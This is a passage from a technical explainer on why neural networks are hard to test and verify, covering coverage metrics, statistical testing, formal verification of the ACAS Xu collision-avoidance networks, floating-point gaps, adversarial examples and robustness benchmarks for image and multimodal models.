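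The coverage would be 100% whatever the weights were, even if they were random. A neuron that had mistakenly learned to brake below 1.5 × speed + 10 would run the same lines as the correct neuron with different numbers, so the mistake would add no extra line of code. Cofer concludes that coverage cannot detect unintended behaviour in a network, or gaps in the requirements or data.

Researchers have tried counting neurons instead of lines of code, for instance by measuring how many neurons were strongly active in at least one test. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) consider this weak evidence about the safety of a whole system. An active neuron shows that a test has reached some part of the network, but no requirement specifies what that part should do.

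Conventional programs have this weakness too when their behaviour depends on a large table of data. A program that looks up a tax rate by postcode may be only three lines long, and one test will execute all of them even if half the rates are wrong. But someone can check each rate against the official list.

### What a run of successful tests can establish

Testers can ignore the inside of a program altogether and treat its failures statistically. Suppose a component fails on a share *p* of the inputs it meets in use. The probability that it passes *n* independent tests, drawn at random from those inputs, is

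(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A component with a 1% failure rate has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or just under 5%, of passing 300 independent random tests. So if a component passes all 300, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 1%. In general, the limit after *n* tests without a failure is about 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is about *e*⁻³, or 0.05.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
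|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million |

The last row is the level Koopman asks for in life-critical uses. Retraining the network after finding a failure produces a new function, so engineers have to start counting again.

This rule works equally well for networks and conventional code because it uses only the test results. For both, the tests must be independent, which successive frames of one video are not, and each kind of input must be as common in the tests as in use. For example, the braking neuron with a weight of 1.8 is wrong at 20 m/s only when the obstacle is between 36 and 40 m away. If engineers test it 3,000 times at that speed with obstacles between 50 and 100 m away, it will pass every time, and the rule will give an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate, even though that rate was 8% in the earlier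 example of dense traffic.

Nobody knows exactly how often each kind of scene will appear in front of a car's camera, and the frequencies change with the season and the city. An attacker who searches for inputs that make the network fail isn't choosing them at random.

### Parnas on interpolation

Engineers can test a physical structure under a few loads and infer how it will behave under loads in between. If a steel beam bends 10 mm under 10 tonnes and 20 mm under 20 tonnes, they can safely assume that it will bend about 15 mm under 15 tonnes. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) argues that software doesn't allow this. David Parnas, one of the founders of software engineering, wrote this set of essays when he resigned from an advisory panel on the US missile-defence programme.

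A beam's behaviour is continuous, so a small enough change in load causes only a small change in bending. A program moves between a huge number of separate states, and changing a single bit can send it down a different branch. Correct results for inputs of 10 and 20 therefore don't guarantee a correct result for 15. Parnas concluded that engineers couldn't rely on testing in software as they do in other fields.

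A ReLU network is more like the beam in this respect. Multiplying by a weight, adding and applying ReLU are all continuous operations, so the network's scores are continuous too. At 20 m/s and 50 m, the braking neuron's score is −10, and it changes by exactly 1 per metre. This one test therefore shows that the car will not brake at any distance from 40 to 60 m at that speed.

The argument requires a limit on how steep the function is, called a Lipschitz constant, *L*. If two inputs are a distance ε apart, their scores differ by at most *L* × ε. A large network can be extremely steep. If each of ten layers can magnify a difference fivefold, the whole network can magnify it by up to 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million. A test then covers only a tiny neighbourhood, possibly smaller than one step in the brightness of one pixel.

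Even a few neurons are enough to hide a failure between tests. Suppose someone subtracts this from the braking score, with *d* for the distance:

1000 × [ReLU(*d* − 37.00) − 2 × ReLU(*d* − 37.01) + ReLU(*d* − 37.02)]

The expression is zero everywhere except between 37.00 and 37.02 m, where it rises to 10 and falls back. At 20 m/s and 37.01 m, it lowers the score from about 3 to about −7, so the car doesn't brake. Tests at every tenth of a metre would all pass. The function is continuous, but the failure is in a band just over a centimetre wide.

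The final decision isn't continuous either. The score may pass smoothly through zero, but the car either brakes or it doesn't.

### How to prove something about every input

A formal proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs that were never tested. The engineer states a property with a condition on the input and a condition on the output, such as "if the distance is below 5 m, the car brakes". A program called a verifier then searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the first condition but produces an output that breaks the second. If the verifier proves that none exists, the property holds.

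The verifier can use the fact that a ReLU network becomes a linear formula once it is clear which ReLUs are on. The small braking network computes

ReLU(2 × speed − distance) + ReLU(5 − distance)

and brakes if the result is positive. It has two ReLUs and therefore at most four cases. For the property above, the verifier doesn't even need all four. If the distance is below 5, then 5 − distance is positive. The other term can't be negative, so the sum is positive and the car always brakes.

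Suppose the engineer asks for a proof that the car never brakes when the distance is more than twice the speed. The verifier will return a counterexample, such as a speed of 1 m/s and a distance of 4 m. Braking is correct in this case because the network is supposed to brake within 5 m, so the error is in the property the engineer stated.

Whether a ReLU network satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is decidable, meaning that some method always eventually gives the correct answer. The network has a finite number of cases, and standard methods for linear problems can settle each one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is also NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it, but no known method can quickly find a counterexample, or rule one out, for every network.

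The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. With enough such pieces, a network can represent any 3-SAT puzzle, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of "this or this or that" conditions. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly.

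The general problem is harder still for conventional programs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell for every program whether it will ever stop, and a similar limit applies to almost any question about what programs do. The difficulty comes from loops that can repeat without a fixed limit. A frozen network of the kind described here avoids it because the network does a fixed number of calculations and then stops.

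In practice, networks are no easier to verify than conventional programs. Undecidability rules out a single method for verifying all programs, but people can still prove a particular program correct by following its structure. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a computer-checked proof that its translation steps preserve the meaning of the source code. The proof covers infinitely many source files because it handles each kind of statement separately. A network with a million weights has no such parts to reason about, so a verifier has to work through the weights.

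### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers described encounters mathematically, with probabilities for what each aircraft might do next, and a program calculated the best advice for every situation on a grid. The resulting table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. According to Katz and colleagues, researchers then trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

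Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction in which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two other quantities, the time until the aircraft are at the same height and the previous advice, determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

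Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If all of them had gone well and were typical of real flights, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 2 failures per million encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this testing insufficient because the networks could still give bad advice on inputs between the tested points.

Their verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It starts by allowing some ReLUs to have impossible values and repairs them one at a time. Only if a ReLU keeps causing trouble does Reluplex split the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the limits on the remaining values often settled all the others. The researchers checked ten properties:

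| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | All proved |
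| 5. If the intruder is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished |
| 8. If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in three other regions | 1 for each | All proved |

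The violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so an aircraft already turning may keep turning even though the intruder is far away. As with the braking network, the property was wrong. The violation of property 8 was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

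In 2017, proving Property 1 alone took more than four days of computing. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property on the same networks, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The verifiers proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

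### From correct advice to safe flights

The ten properties cover individual pieces of advice in parts of the input space, so they don't guarantee that two aircraft will never collide. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, came closer to addressing this by working out the situations in which each piece of advice is safe. They then trained networks on a simplified collision-avoidance table and used Reluplex to search for unsafe advice. It found thousands of counterexamples.

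*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) analyses whole encounters. The method calculates every piece of advice a network could give in each small region, then every position the aircraft could reach by following it, and repeats this until the encounter ends. This proved that networks modelled on the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu, keep aircraft apart, assuming certain limits on how the aircraft move. With looser limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe.

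A network can do better than its table where the two differ. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes a simulated encounter in which the network warned the aircraft seven seconds earlier than the table did and avoided a near collision. The table is exact only at its grid points. Between them the network generalised, and in this encounter its answers happened to be better.

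Other systems have no table to compare with. For a 2023 conference, Cong Liu, Darren Cofer and Denis Osipychev examined a Boeing collision-avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning. Cofer summarises two results from the verifier, Marabou. When both aircraft fly in the same direction and are less than 2,750 m apart, the network always turns its own aircraft away, as the researchers expected. But when an intruder is approaching and has already reached the minimum distance, the network does not turn away. The researchers found this unintended behaviour because they could state in a few numbers what the aircraft ought to do.

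### Proofs about real numbers, computers with rounding

Most verifiers prove properties of an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point numbers and rounds after almost every operation. The deployed network can therefore violate a property that was correctly proved for the idealised one. The verifier may also round its own calculations. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic was far too slow, and they acknowledged that their results were therefore not fully guaranteed.

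In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured how much this matters. Murray tested a program that uses the Lipschitz constant to certify that no picture within a given distance of a test picture gets a different label. The program calculates exactly and has been proved correct for real-number networks, but Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested. These certificates involved pictures at most two millionths apart on the scale used, far less than any change of practical interest. A search at the usual distances found none.

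Murray then tampered with the weights of a network that classifies handwritten digits. He added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the next layer. With exact arithmetic, the two changes practically cancel. With floating-point numbers, adding the million removes digits from the small useful part of each value, much as 0.1 disappeared next to 1e20 in the earlier example. The network still got 98.33% of test pictures right, compared with 98.40% before. The program still certified 9,549 of 10,000, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similar network that classifies small colour photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

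The gap is therefore small for ordinary networks, but someone who controls the weights can exploit it. Engineers can close it by adding a limit on the rounding error to the calculation, as Murray's method does. That method rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. Hand-written numerical code needs the same care, because a proof about real numbers doesn't automatically apply to a program that rounds.

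Rounding also makes verifiers hard to judge. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted range, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would be right under the rules. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the stated conditions exactly.

### How far verifiers have come

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 25 sets of problems and verifiers from eight teams. The 2026 contest had 30 sets and ranked 13 verifiers. The verifier α,β-CROWN won both contests. In the main part of the 2026 contest, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%.

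The leading programs mostly calculate limits instead of checking cases one by one. For example, if the braking neuron receives speeds from 10 to 20 m/s and distances from 50 to 60 m, its score must lie between 2 × 10 − 60 = −40 and 2 × 20 − 50 = −10, so its ReLU is always off in this region. If the distances start at 30 m instead, the upper limit is +10, so the ReLU could be on or off. The program then divides the region and calculates new limits for each part. Graphics chips can do this for thousands of parts at a time.

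The largest image classifier in the contest was VGG-16, which has 138 million weights and takes 150,528 input values, the same number as each picture at the start of this section. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for it. Each property holds if the label of a particular photograph stays the same when certain pixels change slightly. The number of pixels that can change ranges from one to all of them.

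Networks can be hard to verify for reasons other than size. Three networks for recognising traffic signs had fewer than 2 million weights each, but no verifier proved any of their 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. Verifiers can't yet handle language models. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues complain that verified models are not real models, and say that the competition's networks have at most a few million weights. VGG-16 has far more, but large language models have hundreds of billions.

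Engineers can train a network to be easier to prove things about, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list a network for small photographs that labels 83.5% of them correctly. For 66.0%, a verifier can also prove that the label stays the same under changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels labels 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

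The random seed used in training also affects how much a verifier can prove. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits with different seeds. All ten had a test accuracy of about 99.5%, but they differed widely in how many pictures could be verified. At one level of change to the input, the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that an average of 54% of 100 test pictures keep their label, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between networks.

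Verifiers are conventional programs and have bugs too. In the 2026 contest, one new entrant gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, mainly because of a last-minute bug, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, gave none in the main part of the contest.

### Properties that nobody can write down

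The collision-avoidance networks and the braking neuron have closed tasks. Their inputs are a few quantities with known units and ranges, and an engineer can specify the correct output in terms of those quantities. Recognising a pedestrian is an open task. The property to prove would be "if the picture shows a pedestrian, the output is 'pedestrian'", and a verifier needs "the picture shows a pedestrian" expressed as a condition on 150,528 colour values. Nobody knows how to write that condition, and anyone who did could use it as the detector instead of the network. Zheng and colleagues similarly note that safety requirements concern objects and their positions, whereas the network receives pixels.

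Researchers therefore usually prove that the network's label for a given photograph stays the same under small changes. If every value may go up or down by one level or stay the same, the proof covers 3^150,528 variants, or about 10^71,820. That is only about one in 10^290,687 of all possible pictures, and to a person the variants all look like the original photograph. The proof doesn't cover a picture of the same pedestrian one step further to the left. It also relies on a person having labelled the photograph correctly.

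Another approach replaces the missing condition with a second network. One set of problems in the competition uses a network that generates the view from a car, with another vehicle ahead at a chosen distance. The network under test has to estimate that distance from the image. The verifier then has only five inputs to handle: the distance and four numbers that vary the scene. In 2026, the best verifiers proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. But such a proof applies only to images the image-generating network can produce, and somebody still has to show that real roads look like them.

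Cofer therefore expects progress on small networks with a few well-defined inputs, where engineers may be able to rule out unintended behaviour. He calls perception the hardest case because the networks are large and requirements are lacking. Faster verifiers would make large networks easier to check but would not supply the missing requirements.

Like the hand-written speech recogniser, a hand-written pedestrian detector would still lack a specification of the task. Its programmers could prove that it never crashes and always returns a result within a tenth of a second, but not that it recognises pedestrians.

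Zheng and colleagues suggest proving properties of the parts around the network. They recommend a monitor that watches the system and hands control to a simpler, verified controller when it detects danger. For the car, the monitor could be the if-statement, with a radar measuring the distance. Engineers can prove that the car brakes whenever the radar reports an obstacle less than two seconds ahead. They can't prove that the car will slow down for a child on the pavement who is about to run into the road, because neither the radar reading nor the rule contains anything about children.

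## Robustness experiments: small perturbations and changed conditions

Each counterexample that α,β-CROWN found for the traffic-sign networks was a slightly changed picture that the network labelled differently. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Networks can also fail when nobody is trying to fool them, for instance when it is snowing.

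People call both kinds of failure brittleness, but each needs its own measurement. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines robustness to ordinary disturbances as average accuracy over likely disturbances. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst change within a set limit. Suppose one in a million permitted changes to a photograph makes a network mislabel it. For that photograph, the network is almost perfect on the average measure but fails on the worst-case measure.

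### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain the worst case with simple addition. Take a single neuron that receives a whole picture, with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and suppose that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Now change each value by 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each product rises by 0.0001 and the sum moves by

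150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15

If the signs are random, about half the changes push the sum up and half push it down. They mostly cancel, and the typical size of what is left grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04

A shift of 15 can take a score from −5 to 10, which the logistic function converts to a change in probability from 0.7% to 99.995%. A shift of 0.04 changes almost nothing, which is why ordinary camera noise rarely has this effect.

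The braking neuron has only two inputs. Changing each of them by 0.01 moves its score by at most 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03, so this can change the braking decision only within 3 cm of the threshold.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s using a single weighted sum, with no hidden layers. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered in the direction that most increased its error, although people could still read them. A programmer could write the same model as an if-statement that compares the weighted sum with a threshold, and it would be just as easy to fool.

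A larger network for all ten digits got 89.4% of the changed pictures wrong. Adding such pictures to its training cut the figure to 17.9%. Training on pictures with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, as one would expect from the cancelling in the second sum.

The addition argument is incomplete, though. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often a network's formula changes along a line through the input space. The formula changed significantly more often on the line from a picture to its adversarial version than in a random direction. If the linear explanation were complete, the formula would have stayed nearly the same between the two pictures.

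### Patterns that predict well and break easily

The sum also does not explain why training produces weights that anyone can exploit in this way. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that pictures contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the label.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature *f* as any number calculated from a picture *x*. With a label *y* of 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after the worst permitted change to every picture. For example, a feature might be 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, but a permitted change can move it by 3. This feature classifies every unchanged picture correctly. After the worst change, *y* × *f*(*x*) is 1 −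 3 = −2 for every picture, so the feature classifies all of them incorrectly.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps it predict correctly, whether or not the pattern survives small changes to the input. A fragile pattern that people can't see can therefore be as useful to an image classifier as a visible feature such as a pair of ears.

Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed training photographs so that a standard network mistook each one for another class, then relabelled each photograph as that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, such as "cat" on a photograph of a dog. They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and on part of ImageNet, a much larger collection.

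| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. A network that had learned the visible shapes in the last row's training set would have got nearly every test picture wrong, so the faint patterns must carry real information about the classes.

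Patterns in the data don't account for every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) compared each attacked network with four others trained the same way from different random seeds. If a change also affected the other four, it had probably used a pattern in the data. If it affected only the attacked network, it relied on a flaw specific to that network's weights. Such flaws accounted for a sizeable share of the examples when the changes were very small, while larger changes mostly used shared patterns. For changes designed to fool just one network, flipping, cropping or slightly rotating the picture restored the right label about 86% of the time.

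Other critics doubt that the patterns are so alien. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small pieces of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples at least partly to how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. For example, the classifier ResNet-18 calculates 1,000 class scores from 512 internal values, according to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). Ordinary pictures activate few features at once, so the overlap does little harm, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally.

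### What it costs to harden a network

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers keep adding adversarial examples to the training data. It works only partly, and it makes networks less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened networks with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. The robust network's accuracy falls to 75.28% when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels. On ImageNet, hardened networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

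Hardened networks still don't classify pictures as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which two hardened networks disagreed, one preferring "lion", say, and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four networks used to make the pictures each agreed with people about half the time, but their average had to be about 50% because exactly one of the two networks matches whichever label a person chooses. For a fairer comparison, 17 other hardened networks that played no part in making the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

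Attackers also look for inputs that break conventional code, such as a file slightly longer than the memory reserved for it. But a programmer who finds that a length check is missing can add one, and the program will handle ordinary files as well as before. Nobody knows how to remove an image classifier's vulnerability to small perturbations while keeping it as accurate on ordinary images.

### The second ImageNet test

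Most systems encounter bad weather far more often than attackers. The mildest change of conditions is a new set of pictures of the same kind, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built a new test set of 10,000 pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet had used, taking pictures from a similar period and giving paid workers the original labelling instructions.

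Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, which made deep learning famous in 2012, went from 56.5% to 44.0%. The newest networks lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking barely changed. This suggests that the drop did not come from years of competition tuning the networks to the old test, because the newest networks would then have lost the most.

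Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the scores almost exactly matched the old ones.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later traced most of the drop to how the pictures were selected (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). Recht and colleagues had tried to match the old and new pictures by the share of workers who agreed with the label, but with only a few workers per picture, some doubtful pictures got a high share by luck. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The drop is therefore much weaker evidence of brittleness than it first appeared to be.

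Recht and colleagues also tested an older method that used Fisher vectors, a hand-designed way of summarising a picture. Its accuracy fell from 35.1% to 24.1%, about as many points as the deep networks lost.

### Blur, snow and stickers

For more control, Hendrycks and Dietterich used software to add 15 kinds of disturbance to ImageNet's test pictures, including noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five strengths. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, became the standard test of how well image classifiers handle such disturbances.

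ResNet-50, a newer network than AlexNet, made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures. On brightened pictures it made 57% as many, so nearly all of the improvement carried over. On pictures blurred as if by frosted glass it made 89% as many. Averaged over all 15 disturbances tested, the newer networks made fewer errors than AlexNet, but their accuracy fell by about as much as AlexNet's when the pictures were disturbed.

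ImageNet-C has since become a much easier test, partly because modern training sets already contain the kinds of corrupted images that it was meant to present as new. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such set of 400 million web pictures and easily found noisy, blurred and snowy ones.

Li and colleagues invented six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people on sorting the distorted pictures into 16 classes. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, though people were ahead on the strongest version of one. A few years earlier, people had done far better than any network.

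The models' own scores still fell a long way. The table shows one large model before and after extra training on the same distortions.

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Shifted strips and colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Overlaid shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic of other pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
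| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The second column shows that the distorted pictures still contained enough information for higher scores than those in the first. Broader training data has closed much of the gap by covering more conditions. That may be enough for a camera in ordinary rain, since the web has many rainy photographs, but it helps less with a condition that nobody has photographed.

### Models that take both pictures and text

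Multimodal models, which answer written questions about pictures, show the same mix of progress and odd weaknesses. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 models with freely available weights under 133 picture changes. On a general test of visual questions, most mild changes lowered scores by a point or less. A strong change in brightness lowered them by only 1.6 points on average, but mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1, and turning the picture upside down lowered them more than almost any strong disturbance. The largest drops came from resampling, which changes a picture's resolution, and from stretching parts of the picture.

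Some commercial models score only slightly lower on ordinary bad photographs. *RobustMAD* (2026) tested models as assistants for industrial inspection, using blurred or poorly lit pictures. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) asked models to describe scientific figures after blurring parts of them. Each row below compares a model's score with its own normal score. The tests differ too much to compare models with each other.

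| Model | Normal score | Changed condition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.75 | Low-quality photographs | 93.02 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.26 | Low-quality photographs | 79.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | Blur, missing details recoverable from context | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | Blur, missing details not recoverable | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | Worst of 133 changes | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | Worst of 133 changes | 61.3 |

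GPT-5.2's lower score with unrecoverable details may not be a sign of brittleness, because a person couldn't read those details either. The two Qwen models are better evidence. The larger one has over seven times as many weights and scores slightly better on normal pictures, but its largest drop in score is no smaller than the other model's. Saxena and colleagues found no general link between size and robustness.

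Extra reasoning doesn't make up for a degraded image. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that every model tested lost accuracy on severely degraded images, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting one model reason in words before answering left its score practically unchanged, at 60.02 with reasoning and 60.15 without.

For text, rewording can be enough to change the conditions. Suppose a model reads "A car is doing 20 m/s and an obstacle is 30 m ahead" and has to apply the two-second rule. Its answer should stay the same if the obstacle comes first in the sentence or the car is described as red, but should change if the distance becomes 50 m. A model that has learned to respond to particular phrases can get either case wrong, as the BERT copies did when subject and object were swapped. *RemoteShield* (2026) cites studies in which multimodal models changed their answers when the wording changed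 but the meaning did not. The picture tests above don't measure this because they keep the question the same.

A hand-written program that finds the speed by searching for "m/s" will fail on "metres per second", which a modern language model handles easily.

### From artificial disturbances to real cameras

An artificial disturbance changes only one thing in a picture, so the cause of any new error is clear, but software-generated snow only approximates real snow. Natural test sets use real images, but the causes of errors are harder to identify. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes ImageNet-A as a set of unaltered photographs that are hard for standard networks because of unusual objects, viewpoints, backgrounds or contexts. If a network fails on a photograph of a dog on a roof, you can't tell from the score whether the roof or the camera angle caused the error.

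Image generators offer a compromise, because they can add snow to a scene gradually. But networks are less accurate on generated pictures even before any snow is added, so *CNS-Bench* (2025) first had to adjust its generator to produce pictures more like ImageNet's.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well artificial disturbances predict real failures in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*. They used pictures that other researchers had photographed again from a screen or a print, under many camera and lighting conditions. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the pictures it normally got right and ranked them by its average confidence in the right label under artificial disturbances, treating those with the lowest confidence as the riskiest.

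Under mild conditions, the riskiest fifth of the pictures contained 67% of the failures on screen and 45% of those in print. Ranking by confidence on the clean pictures alone found 58% and 36%, and a random fifth would contain about 20%. Artificial disturbances are a useful guide to what to test first, but testing only that fifth would have missed a third of the screen failures and more than half of the print failures.

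### Assumptions that a program can check

Conventional code also fails when its assumptions don't hold, as the braking if-statement would on an icy road.

Programmers can often turn such assumptions into checks that run before the rest of the code:

```
if speed < 0 or speed > 40 or temperature < 3:
    warn_driver()
```

The first two conditions are exact checks for a reversing car and for a speed above the operational design domain's limit of 40 m/s. The third is only a rough substitute for "the road may be icy", since a thermometer can't detect ice. Somebody also has to think of each check and update it when the code moves to a new product, which did not happen with Ariane 5.

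The same checks work just as well in front of the braking neuron. If engineers had trained it only at 18 to 22 m/s, they could add a line of code that rejects every other speed, and the bad rule it had learned for 50 m/s would never cause an accident. The check is possible because the input has a known unit and range.

A camera network's operational design domain might be "daylight, no snow", but the program can check this only from colour values. It can reject a completely black picture, but it can't test whether a picture resembles the training pictures in every way that matters, because nobody can list those ways. Even during development, when they have plenty of time and the whole training set, engineers struggle to judge which conditions their data cover. EASA's *MLEAP*, a 2024 study that the agency commissioned from Airbus Protect and two partners, tried many methods for this and concluded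 that all of them "remain fuzzy" and need expert interpretation.

### Confidence scores and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A system can use the network's own confidence score as a substitute for a check. For example, it can act on answers that score at least 0.8 and pass the rest to a person. This helps with many ordinary errors, but it can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs.

The badly trained braking neuron shows why. It learned to brake below 1.5 × speed + 10, so at 50 m/s with an obstacle 90 m away, its score is 85 − 90 = −5. The logistic function turns this into a 0.7% probability that the car should brake. The neuron therefore assigns a 99.3% probability to not braking, but the car should brake because the correct threshold is 100 m. The neuron's confidence depends on how far the input is from the learned threshold, not on whether the training data included speeds near 50 m/s.

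Large networks can be as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. The digit network that misclassified 89.4% of Goodfellow and colleagues' altered images had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

Changed conditions can also shift a network's confidence so that the system rejects a right label or accepts a wrong one. Wei and colleagues give an example with two pictures, in which the system accepts a label only if the network's confidence is at least 0.8. A disturbance lowers the network's confidence in the first picture's label from 0.9 to 0.6, so the system rejects the label even though it is still right. For the second picture, the network goes from 0.6 confidence in the right label to 0.8 in a wrong one, which the system accepts.

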